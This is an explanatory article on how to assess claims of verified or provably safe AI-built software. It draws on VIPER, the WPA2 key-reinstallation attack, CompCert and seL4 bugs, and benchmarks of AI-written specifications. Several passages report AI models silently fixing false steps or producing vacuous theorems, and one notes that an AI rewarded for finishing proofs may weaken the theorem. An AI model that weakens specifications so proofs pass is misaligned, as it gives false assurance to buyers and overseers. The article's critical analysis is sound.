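# How to assess claims of provable safety and verified correctness made by AI companies

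## What is a company claiming when it calls AI verified or provably correct?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a precisely described system has a precisely stated property. For decades it was so slow that engineers reserved it for small, critical software such as aircraft controls. AI models now write many of the proofs, and AI companies use "verified", "provably correct" and "provably safe" to describe code, chatbot answers and whole products. Sergey's lecture slides, *What We Talk about When We Talk about Formally Verified Systems*, define formal verification as proving correctness "with respect to a given rigorous specification". Companies tend to drop that qualification in their marketing, which is the main reason their claims are hard to judge.

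### The parts of a verification claim

The computer scientist Regehr splits a verification argument into five parts: the program, a model that gives the program a mathematical meaning, a property that people care about, a mathematical version of that property, and a proof that the model has it. Even when the program has no bugs and the property is useful, the model, the mathematical version of the property or the proof can be wrong.

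The specification is the mathematical version of the property, a precise statement of what the system should do. The model is the mathematical description of the program, machine or world used in a proof in place of the real thing. It is different from an AI model, which is the trained system behind a chatbot. Regehr recalls a talk in which a well-known researcher presented a sound argument about some code in C, a common programming language. Regehr objected that nothing in the analysis ruled out attacks that corrupt the program's memory. The speaker replied that his result was sound for a model of C in which memory errors do not occur. Even if his proof was flawless, an attacker could still break in by corrupting memory.

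A proof establishes a theorem, and most theorems have hypotheses, which are conditions that must hold for the theorem to apply. For example, the theorem "If the list has fewer than a million entries, the program puts it in order" gives no assurance about a list of two million. An axiom is a statement that the proof relies on but that nobody proves. Every proof has to start from some axioms, but an author can also add one that assumes the hard part of what needs to be proved.

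People and AI models write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or F* that also checks them mechanically. In Lean and Rocq, a small part of the software, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that Lean is a big piece of code but that anyone relying on a result has to trust only the kernel. Users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers. AI authorship therefore matters less here than elsewhere, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof.

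The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it says but that no proof covers. The compiler, the hardware and the supporting software that runs alongside the program are usually part of it too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that a machine-checked proof shows only that "this theorem follows from these definitions and axioms". People must still judge whether the model matches the program and whether the specification captures what they want.

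### A proof, a test and a sorting program

A test runs a program on inputs that somebody chose, while a proof covers every input that the theorem allows. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes testing as making "exists" claims (there is an input on which the program fails) and formal verification as making "forall" claims. A program that sorts lists of numbers, for example, has infinitely many possible inputs, so a million successful tests leave nearly all of them untried.

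Suppose a company announces a verified sorting function, and the theorem behind the announcement is this:

> For every list of whole numbers, the function returns a list in order from smallest to largest.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the theorem for every possible input, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is short and correct, and a proof assistant will accept it. Yet a single test would show that the program is useless, since it returns an empty list when given 3, 1, 2.

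The theorem lacks a condition. Sullivan, in *Week 9*, of a programming course taught with Lean, states the full specification, and course material from Pomona College has the same definition in Rocq. In words:

> For every list of whole numbers, the function returns a list in order from smallest to largest, and that list contains exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times.

The empty-list program now fails on every list except the empty one. The new condition would not be enough alone either, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Without the phrase about the number of times, a program that turned 1, 2, 2 into 1, 2 would pass.

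A finite proof can cover infinitely many lists. Sullivan, for example, proves that insertion sort meets its full specification. Insertion sort sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the number where it belongs. The proof shows that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list, and that the insertion adds that number without losing or duplicating any others. The empty list is already sorted. If the method works for lists of some length, the two insertion results show that it also works for lists one number longer, so it works for lists of every length.

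The repaired claim is much stronger than the first one but still narrow. It covers whole numbers but not names or dates, and it doesn't limit how long the program may take. In Lean's mathematics, whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, but many commercial programs store numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a company shipping such a program needs a model that accounts for the difference. Regehr mentions another trap. Under a traditional definition of correctness, a program must either return the right result or never finish, so a sorting program that runs forever counts as correct.

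Regehr counts the missing "same elements" condition among the famous examples of faulty specifications. No proof assistant would have detected it. Fedorin (2026) points out in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification fits its purpose is entirely separate from whether a program meets it, and that for most software the purpose lies in the world outside the program. Someone who knows what the sorted list is for therefore has to read the theorem to check that it specifies what is needed.

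### Writing the claim out in full

A scope statement writes out a claim in full by naming the property, the artifact claimed to have it, the inputs covered, the assumptions made and the tool that checked it. An artifact is a file that an outsider can inspect or run, such as a proof, a theorem statement or the finished program. Writing a claim this way is useful mainly because it makes missing details easy to see.

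Menlo Ventures, the lead investor in the start-up Axiom Math, wrote of Axiom's technology: "It cannot hallucinate, and it can prove its outputs are safe." The same announcement explains that Axiom's systems produce outputs in Lean. A scope statement on that basis would run roughly as follows:

When Axiom's system delivers a program with a Lean proof, Lean's kernel has accepted a proof that a stated model of the program has a stated property. The proof covers every input that meets the theorem's hypotheses. The result depends on the listed axioms and on the trusted base working correctly.

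The claim no longer includes the word "safe", so a buyer has to ask which property replaces it. "Cannot hallucinate" also means less than it first seemed to. Menlo Ventures itself says that when the system produces a flawed proof, the checking catches the error, so the system does make mistakes. The useful guarantee is that a flawed proof does not pass the checker, and that guarantee covers only what the theorem states.

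Some companies come much closer to a full statement. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a London start-up whose tool, Alan, searches for proofs that software obeys rules set by its engineers. The start-up's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on pools of depositors' money. For one type of Curve pool, Alan proved that no user can take more than a set limit from depositors, whatever users do and in whatever order. HOL4, a proof assistant that uses no AI, checked every step. This claim includes a property, a range of inputs and a tool. To complete it, a buyer would also want the exact version of the pool's code, the size of the limit, and the assumptions about the compiler and the underlying blockchain.

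### Different claims under the same words

A proof about code establishes that a program, as modeled, has the listed properties for all the inputs covered. Harmonic, an AI company in Palo Alto, sells this kind of checking for C software and chip designs. According to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware*, its system, Aristotle, reports which properties it proved, which it could not prove, and the assumptions behind each result. That is most of what a scope statement needs. Other descriptions are harder to use. *Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) presents an Amazon product as "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". A hypervisor is the software that keeps customers apart on a shared server. The paper names the property, isolation between customers, and cites about 260,000 lines of machine-checked proof, but the line count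 measures effort and doesn't show what the theorem leaves out.

A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its axioms and definitions. The proof doesn't depend on a model of a physical machine, which could be inaccurate, so a reader mostly needs to check that the formal statement matches the headline claim. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* reports that Aristotle produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Math Olympiad, "eliminating hallucinations". The guarantee covers those five solutions, but not the system's English explanations or code that nobody has checked.

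To check a chatbot's answer logically, a system translates the answer and a set of rules into logic and tests whether the two agree. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) describes a product that withholds an answer unless it can prove the answer correct under the rules of a field such as tax. A successful check shows that the translated answer fits the translated rules. It doesn't show whether both translations were accurate or whether the rules themselves were right.

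Other products offer proof that a particular computation took place. In the cryptographic version, the provider first publishes a short code that identifies one exact AI model, including the numbers that training produced, without revealing those numbers. The provider then supplies a small file with each answer that anyone can check. It would be computationally infeasible to produce a valid file for an answer that did not come from running that model on that question. In the hardware version, called attestation, a processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software loaded into a protected area and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The protected software can then sign its outputs. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the chip.

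Both methods address a real worry, that a provider could charge for a large AI model but quietly run a cheaper one, or that an intruder could alter answers on their way to the customer. But neither method shows that an answer is right. Buliani and colleagues imagine a lender whose chatbot tells a customer that 8 percent down is enough for a mortgage, when the lender requires 20 percent. Because the mistake came from the agreed AI model itself, a proof of computation would still be valid, and would confirm that the model answered "8 percent". Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same question could bring "8 percent" one day and "20 percent" the next, each with a valid proof. Likewise, a proof of computation for the useless sorting program would correctly confirm that it received 3, 1, 2 and returned an empty list.

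A proof of computation is more useful when combined with a proof about the code. If a company has proved that a sorting program meets the full specification, and a proof of computation shows that this exact program produced a given list, then the list is correctly sorted, provided that both trusted bases hold. This combination isn't available for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has a specification of the right answer to every question users might ask.

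The most ambitious claim is about the behavior of an AI model itself. A proof of this claim would show that the AI model, as mathematically described, never does what the specification forbids. If the specification forbids harm in the physical world, the proof also needs a model of that world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* urges extreme skepticism toward claims that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

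### Why the claims multiplied in 2025 and 2026

Formal verification was rare because it was expensive. According to Dina, specialists take months or years to write proofs by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI has removed that obstacle. The company's project with the start-up Theorem and Google DeepMind's work on the messaging software Signal have both produced public, AI-written proofs about real code. Demand rose at the same time, because AI models write code faster than people can review it and have become good at finding and exploiting bugs. Sequent grew out of a bug that its chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced in 2021 into the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for the Ethereum blockchain. Two years later, attackers used it to drain more than $60 million from Curve and other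 projects.

Investors followed, putting about $419 million into the five rounds below within about a year. The Star's *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) describes a wave of young companies, including Axiom, Harmonic and Logical Intelligence, and reports that Axiom had about 20 employees when its valuation reached $1.6 billion. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports on a company co-founded by Ilya Sergey, whose definition is quoted above.

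| Company | Funding round | What it offers to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $120 million, November 2025 | Stated properties of C software and chip designs | EconoTimes |
| Axiom Math | $200 million, March 2026 | AI-generated code, with proofs in Lean | Menlo Ventures |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million, June 2026 | AI answers in tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance | SiliconANGLE |
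| &Truth | $70 million, October 2026 | Code in various languages against formal requirements | Kim |
| Sequent | $2.2 million, November 2026 | Safety rules that engineers state in plain language | Dina |

Smaller firms compete in the same market. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that Theorem, an Anthropic partner, raised $6 million in a funding round. Theorem sells to engineers who want guarantees before they merge a change into critical systems.

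Companies' sales claims have grown bolder as funding has increased. According to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026), Axiom wants to end the risk of hallucinations "once and for all". Buliani and colleagues advise start-ups to answer doubts about their AI with "mathematical certainty". &Truth claims that AI speeds up formal verification at least 100-fold and that its own automation adds another factor of 100, but Kim notes that the announcement gave no benchmark results for either figure. Sergey himself set a stricter standard, telling Kim that trust should rest on proof that others can check and not on any company's word, "including ours".

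Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" as soon as possible. He would replace it with "formally verifying X properties of Y" and a list of what the proof covers, what it leaves out and what the reader has to trust. When researchers called the compiler CompCert or the operating-system core seL4 formally verified, he says, colleagues assumed that the properties were substantial, because the work was hard and the researchers' reputations depended on it. These projects also earned their standing through extensive peer review and the systems that other people built on them, he adds, and they still had bugs. By Keles's rough guess, AI has since increased the volume of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, and that kind of scrutiny cannot keep up.

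His argument is hard to dismiss because it holds even if all the new proofs are correct. The old label was informative because proofs took so much work that it would have been strange to produce one for something trivial. Now that they take less work, trivial proofs are easy to produce, as the empty-list program shows. Tolmach and Klaus, who work in the industry, take a similar view that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models.

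Better wording helps some claims more than others. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state fairly exactly what an engine should do, while a good seat depends on guidelines, taste and what drivers ask for. A company may well prove particular properties of a user interface, but in his view there is no single notion of a correct interface.

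## When have earlier claims of proven software and hardware turned out to be overstated?

Overstated claims of proof are about as old as the sale of verified products. In the best-documented cases, the machine-checked proofs held up. The problems were unproved steps, real-world features that the model left out, and sales material that described a partial proof as complete.

### The VIPER microprocessor

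In the 1980s, John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott, researchers at a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, designed a microprocessor called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) for systems whose failure could kill people. They kept it very simple so that it would be easier to reason about. MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines* how they planned a chain of proofs through four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the last, but the chain was never finished.

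| Description of the chip | What it contains | Evidence that it matches the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | What each instruction should do to the memory and registers | None needed |
| Major-state machine | The sequence of steps in carrying out an instruction | A complete machine-checked proof |
| Block model | The main components, such as the arithmetic unit | An unfinished proof, which skipped a level and aimed directly at the top |
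| Gate-level design | The logic circuits from which manufacturers made the chip | Simulation and informal argument |

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did the machine-checked work under contract. Her first proof, which linked the top two levels, took six months and more than a million logical steps. Cullyer had already proved the same link by hand in three weeks, but Brock and Hunt (1991) point out in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* that Cohn's work invalidated his proof. The major-state description tested whether the previous instruction was legal, when it should have tested the one just fetched. The designers had not built the chips from that description, so the chips did not have this fault.

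Cohn thought that even her completed proof guaranteed little. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she explains that both descriptions used the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never had to work out what the formula meant and could not show that the chip adds correctly. Her second proof did deal with arithmetic. She derived what the block model does with each instruction, in more than seven million steps, but stopped in 1988 without showing that the results match the top-level specification.

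The Malvern team checked the gate-level design by simulating more than 6,000 input patterns meant to represent every possible case, but Brock and Hunt found that nobody had proved that the patterns did so. The team had also checked the arithmetic unit only in slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole. The top-level specification left out external resets and the chip's automatic stop when memory fails to respond, so no proof against it could cover these safety features.

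In October 1986, *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". The Malvern team's own paper, at the end of that year, made clear that part of the chain of proof was unfinished. Charter Technologies, a small English company, licensed some of the technology and began selling it. Its brochure of December 1987 offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and a form for a 1988 symposium at the Malvern laboratory used the same words. Cohn wrote that assertions like the brochure's "could have catastrophic results" if people took them as assurances that the design could not fail.

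In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to go into critical equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates. But Brock and Hunt, in a review commissioned by NASA, concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". Cullyer, who had left Malvern by then, wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft of the review.

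VIPER's first commercial user was Teknis, an Australian company building a control system for railway crossings. In July 1990 it threatened to sue for misrepresentation, according to a *Computer Weekly* article reproduced in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990). Charter said it had not seen Cohn's critical report until mid-1989, about a year after the Malvern laboratory received it. The ministry replied that the matter depended on "interpretation of the words used".

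Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. VIPER had been selling badly, partly because it was too slow and simple for many uses. Hansard (1991) records that in May a minister acknowledged a "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved. He said that no errors had turned up in the design, that it was still the best available for safety-critical work, and that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it. By June Hansard mentioned Charter's liquidators. The company had collapsed before the case could come to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof, and a misled buyer today has to rely on the general law on false claims.

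Claims about VIPER overstated the evidence that the chip was correct. Customers paid for a proof that did not exist, and few could have discovered this themselves. VIPER may well have been a better chip than its competitors, since its designers had checked it unusually thoroughly, and MacKenzie reports that nobody found a bug in the chips.

### Whether a proof can reach a physical machine

VIPER revived a decade-old argument that program verification was bound to fail. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it, use the result and sometimes find the mistake. Even with that scrutiny, a published proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found a fatal flaw. They thought nobody would give such attention to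 a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program. A programmer who got the message "VERIFIED" would have to take it on faith, and still wouldn't know how safe the program was or what would happen beyond its limits.

They feared that such faith would make systems more dangerous, because designers would remove safeguards that seemed unnecessary after a proof. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already decided against special provisions for handling errors, since errors "should not occur in verified programs".

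De Millo and colleagues also objected that people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no proof can cover that step. Real requirements are messy, too. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

The journal printed readers' replies in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared testing a program on a few cases to checking a theorem by drawing diagrams, as geometers did before Euclid. He wrote that a program without a demonstration of why it works is only a conjecture. Another correspondent, who believed in verification, accepted that nobody can prove that a specification captures what users want, and that people should therefore expect verified programs to have bugs, such as mailing out a check for $0.00 because the specification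 didn't rule it out.

Richard Hill of the market research company A.C. Nielsen thought proofs addressed the smaller problem. He cited a survey of 69 organizations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent of the time spent on maintaining and improving software, while enhancements for users took 40 percent.

De Millo and colleagues were wrong to predict that the message for a real-life program would never read "VERIFIED". Researchers have since verified a working compiler and the core of an operating system, and proof assistants remove much of the need for people to read every line of a proof. The objection about specifications has held up much better, and Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, was still asking, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" In a comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complains that the original paper contrasted sensible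 engineering with a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held, though he adds that there were, unfortunately, quite a few of them.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that logic can establish the properties of an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but logic alone cannot establish how a program running on a computer will behave, because that is a physical process. A proof can show at most what will happen if the machine works as modeled. Ten prominent researchers replied in the same journal that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, since verification did not aim at an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware.

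They had a point about the specialists, but VIPER's brochure was promising a proof about a chip at the time. Kershaw, the project's leader, later agreed with Fetzer, accepting in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that nobody can strictly claim a "proof" of any physical device. His team had instead guarded against manufacturing faults by having two companies make the chip using different processes.

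Proofs about hardware are still useful despite Fetzer's argument, because engineers can test whether a machine matches its model, and a proof can rule out design errors that would otherwise affect every copy. The claims about VIPER also failed at an intermediate step in the chain, where a proof was possible but unfinished, so Fetzer's argument does not excuse them. MacKenzie notes a possible defense, that the critics' standard was too strict because most published mathematics is not fully formal either. But mathematicians can read each other's arguments and object to them, which a company buying a chip generally cannot do.

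### A Wi-Fi attack that left the proof intact

A finished proof can also mislead. WPA2, the security standard that has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s, relies on a four-message handshake. When a phone joins a network, it and the router use these messages to confirm that both know the password and to agree on a fresh encryption key. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity.

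Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2's encryption twelve years later, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), without contradicting that proof. The attack works like this:

1. The router sends the third message of the handshake. The phone replies with the fourth and installs the new key.
2. An attacker within radio range blocks the fourth message.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
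4. The phone installs the same key a second time, which resets a counter to its starting value.

WPA2 combines the counter with the key to produce a stream of digits that scrambles each packet. The encryption is safe only if no combination of key and counter repeats. After the reset, the phone reuses earlier streams to scramble new packets. An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out its stream and then read another packet scrambled with the same one. Some Android and Linux devices were even more exposed. They had erased the key from memory after first installing it, so the second time they installed a key of all zeros.

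In the standard attack, the attacker never learns the key and neither side mistakes the other's identity, so both of the proved properties still hold. The model covered the messages and the secrecy of the key, but not when a device installs the key or what happens to the counter. The claim that the handshake was proved secure was true of the two properties, but it didn't mean that Wi-Fi traffic was safe, which nobody had proved.

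Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a more detailed model that included the counters and key installation, and proved that the patched protocol resists this kind of attack.

### Looking for bugs in verified software

Two studies searched systematically for bugs in verified programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested CompCert and other C compilers. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so a faulty one can break a program that was correct as written. CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behavior.

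The researchers built a tool, Csmith, that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the printed numbers. A mismatch meant at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

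CompCert had bugs too. Some were in the part that first processes the C source, which the proof did not cover at the time, and these made CompCert silently produce wrong code. Others came from the model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the 16-bit limit on numbers in certain instructions, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions with numbers that were too big. The next tool to process the code rejected them, so a user would have seen an error message rather than a faulty program.

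The result was still a success for verification. Csmith found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler tested, where the compiler rearranges code to make it faster, but found none in CompCert's verified middle stages. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not find any case where CompCert's development version produced wrong code.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems have to keep several computers consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

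Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, where a fault can make a bad program pass as verified. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Most of the bugs were therefore at the verification boundary, where code covered by checked proofs meets code that is trusted without them. For instance, Chapar's proof relied on the network never delivering the same message twice, but the connecting code did not prevent duplicates.

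Neither study gives a bug rate for verified software in general. Csmith covers only part of the C language, and the three distributed systems were research projects whose connecting code was probably less polished than a commercial product's. But both studies show that the boundary between verified and unverified parts is a good place to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test that boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

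### What careful projects publish

Verification can find many defects that early testing misses, as it did in seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps other programs apart. Klein and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that early testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and that proving the code matched its specification exposed another 144.

The seL4 project publishes a list of what its proofs assume. The hardware must work as the proofs model it. The start-up code and some short passages of assembly code must be correct, because the main proofs do not cover them. Devices that can write directly to memory must be switched off, restricted or trusted. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but a later proof about the compiled program removed that assumption for some processors.

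An engineer who plans to add a network card can see from such a list that the proofs don't rule out the card overwriting seL4's memory, and can restrict the card's access. VIPER's brochure gave customers no comparable list, although Cohn had written most of one.

Hardware companies have also learned to describe their proofs more precisely. CHERIoT-Ibex is a small processor with built-in memory protection. According to Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox*, its proof checks that the design performs the same memory operations as its specification for any stream of instructions. This claim is much narrower than "a proof that the chip conforms", and an outsider can tell what it leaves out. The announcement in Design and Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* adds that nobody should rely on a single verification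 technique.

### How a sound proof becomes an overstated claim

Organizations still make broad claims. DARPA (2025), the US military's research agency, says it has tools that can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" across nearly all of the Defense Department's existing and future systems. Formal methods have a good record, but the cases above show several ways a system could have a correct proof and still have an exploitable vulnerability.

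The model may be wrong or incomplete, like the Wi-Fi model that left out key installation and the PowerPC model that left out the size of a number. The property may be too narrow, as in Cohn's first proof, which would have held even if VIPER could not add. The fault may also be in the unproved parts around the verified code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs and where critics of a verified cryptographic library also looked for bugs in 2026. "Exploitable vulnerabilities" are especially hard to specify, because attackers look for whatever the model omits.

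The remaining problem is that marketing can leave out the assumptions behind a proof. Cohn noticed that a formal theorem has to state its assumptions, while "advertising material and so on" can easily overlook them. This can happen without anyone lying. The Malvern team disclosed the unfinished links in a technical paper, but the brochure left them out. MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, argues that both commerce and regulation tempt people to claim certainty. A regulator that demands proof, or a customer who pays extra for it, gives the seller a reason to claim it before the work is complete.

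## Does the theorem say what the company says it says?

No proof checker can tell whether a specification captures what people want, because checkers work only on formal statements. If someone wrote down what people want in formal terms, so that a checker could compare it with the specification, that would be a second specification, which could also be wrong.

This gap matters more now that an AI model can write the specification, the program and the proof together, sometimes without anyone reading the specification. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI system rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

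Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification faithful if it accepts exactly the behavior that the informal description allows. Their example is a program that searches a sorted list for a number. It should return the position where the number first appears, counting from zero, or -1 if the number is missing. The specification can go wrong in at least four ways:

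| Mistake in the specification | Case that exposes it | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| It requires each number in the list to be larger than the one before | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is valid | The proof can succeed, but it doesn't cover lists with repeats |
| It doesn't require the list to be sorted | The list 3, 2, 3 is not valid | A correct program that relies on the order fails |
| It doesn't allow the answer -1 | 24 is not in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A correct program fails |
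| It accepts any position where the number appears | For 20 in the same list, it accepts position 3 as well as position 1 | A wrong program can pass |

When a correct program fails verification, engineers look for the cause. The mistakes in the top and bottom rows are more dangerous for a buyer, because the proof succeeds and nothing draws attention to the problem.

### True theorems that are worthless

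The simplest fault is a conclusion that is too weak, like the one that let an empty list count as sorted. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should pick the shortest list from a collection. An AI-written specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

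Some theorems have no useful content. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, studied autoformalization, in which an AI model translates ordinary mathematical language into a formal statement. They changed 13 to 12 in a correct step, "the length of the line segment is 13 units". GPT-5.2 translated the false step as "12 = 12", which is true. In another case, they altered a formula so that a customer's change equaled the amount paid plus the cost. Claude Opus 4.7 made this formula both a hypothesis and the conclusion of the theorem, so the proof only had to repeat the hypothesis.

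Impossible hypotheses are harder to spot. One of the exercises says that x is a real number, which means that it can be a fraction or any other point on the number line, and that 3^x = 5. (The value of x is about 1.46.) Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, so 3^(x+2) = 45. Cornish and colleagues changed 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina, an AI model trained for this kind of translation. A faithful translation would have been a false statement, which nobody could prove. Kimina instead produced a theorem that says:

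> For every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and with that small change the false claim has a valid proof:

1. Suppose that x is a natural number and that 3^x = 5.
2. Then x must be less than 3, because 3^3 is already 27.
3. That leaves 0, 1 and 2, for which 3^x is 1, 3 and 9. None of these is 5.
4. The supposition is therefore impossible. In standard logic anything follows from an impossible supposition, including 3^(x+2) = 51.

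Lean is right to accept this proof. An "if ... then" statement about all natural numbers is false only if some number meets the condition and breaks the conclusion, and here no number meets the condition. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The same proof would work with 52 or a million in place of 51. When Kimina translated the original step, with the correct value of 45, it made x a real number. A company that used such a tool to check an AI model's reasoning would have reported the incorrect step as formally verified, with a genuine Lean proof as evidence.

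Narrowing the type of input can make a theorem worthless even when its hypotheses can be satisfied. In Lean, dividing natural numbers discards the remainder, so 1 divided by anything larger than 1 is 0. Cornish and colleagues altered an equation between two fractions to make it false. Qwen Plus, an AI model from Alibaba, translated it using natural numbers, which turned both sides into 0 and made the equation true. Similar problems can arise in commercial software, where, for example, a theorem about payments in whole dollars does not cover a payment of $9.99.

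### A model that is not the code

A theorem can have a sensible conclusion and realistic hypotheses but describe the wrong program. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well AI models can describe real systems in TLA+, a specification language. In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+*, the team behind the test recalls asking Claude for a model of Etcd, a data store that runs on several servers and keeps them in agreement using a published method called Raft. Claude's model passed the syntax check and ran without trouble, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the Raft paper and reflected very little of Etcd's own code. A proof about that model would apply to Raft and could miss any bug that Etcd's programmers had introduced.

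Smaller departures from the code can also undermine a proof. ZooKeeper, another system for coordinating servers, has them elect a leader by exchanging votes. When a server changes its vote, the real code overwrites the old one, but a model written by Claude Sonnet kept both, so a count could include votes that servers had withdrawn. The model also blocked any message from a later round of voting than the server's own. The real code moves the server to the later round and then handles the message, which happens in every election. A proof that this model never misbehaves would therefore not cover situations that occur routinely in the real system.

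Leading AI models tested on SysMoBench scored near 100 percent for syntax, but on average only about 46 percent for matching the recorded behavior of the real code and 41 percent for satisfying key safety properties. Specula, an AI agent that the SysMoBench team built for this work, now gets full marks for both behavior and safety properties. AI can therefore model real code well, but a buyer has to ask how a particular company produced its model of the code and what it compared that model with.

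### How often AI-written specifications are unfaithful

Cornish and colleagues built their test from 12,784 steps in mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct. They made a false version of each step, asked eight AI models to translate both versions into Lean, and then had a separate AI model try to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step could be proved, the translating model had silently corrected the error.

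All four AI models trained specially for translation often corrected errors silently, and those best at translating correct steps were also the most likely to do so. The researchers think this is probably a side effect of training the models to produce Lean code that works. Four general-purpose models silently corrected far fewer errors, but they had explicit instructions not to fix mistakes, which may have helped. The method gives only a minimum rate of unfaithful translation, because it can't detect a translation that turns a true statement into a different true statement.

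Automatic repair can have the same effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and keeps revising each translation until Lean can process it. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. When a student's mistake made a formula impossible to express in Lean, the system tended to fix the mistake, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

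*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for harder mathematics. An AI agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from graduate-level textbooks into Lean, and it could look up definitions and see Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations as well formed, but AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent as matching the textbook's meaning. (An earlier version of the paper, with 400 statements, gave the widely quoted figures of 89.5 and 60.5 percent.) Human reviewers then checked the 67 translations that were well formed but rejected by the judges, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So almost a quarter of the 227 statements became valid Lean with a different meaning.

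When the agent had no other tools, access to error messages raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127. The number that were well formed but rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

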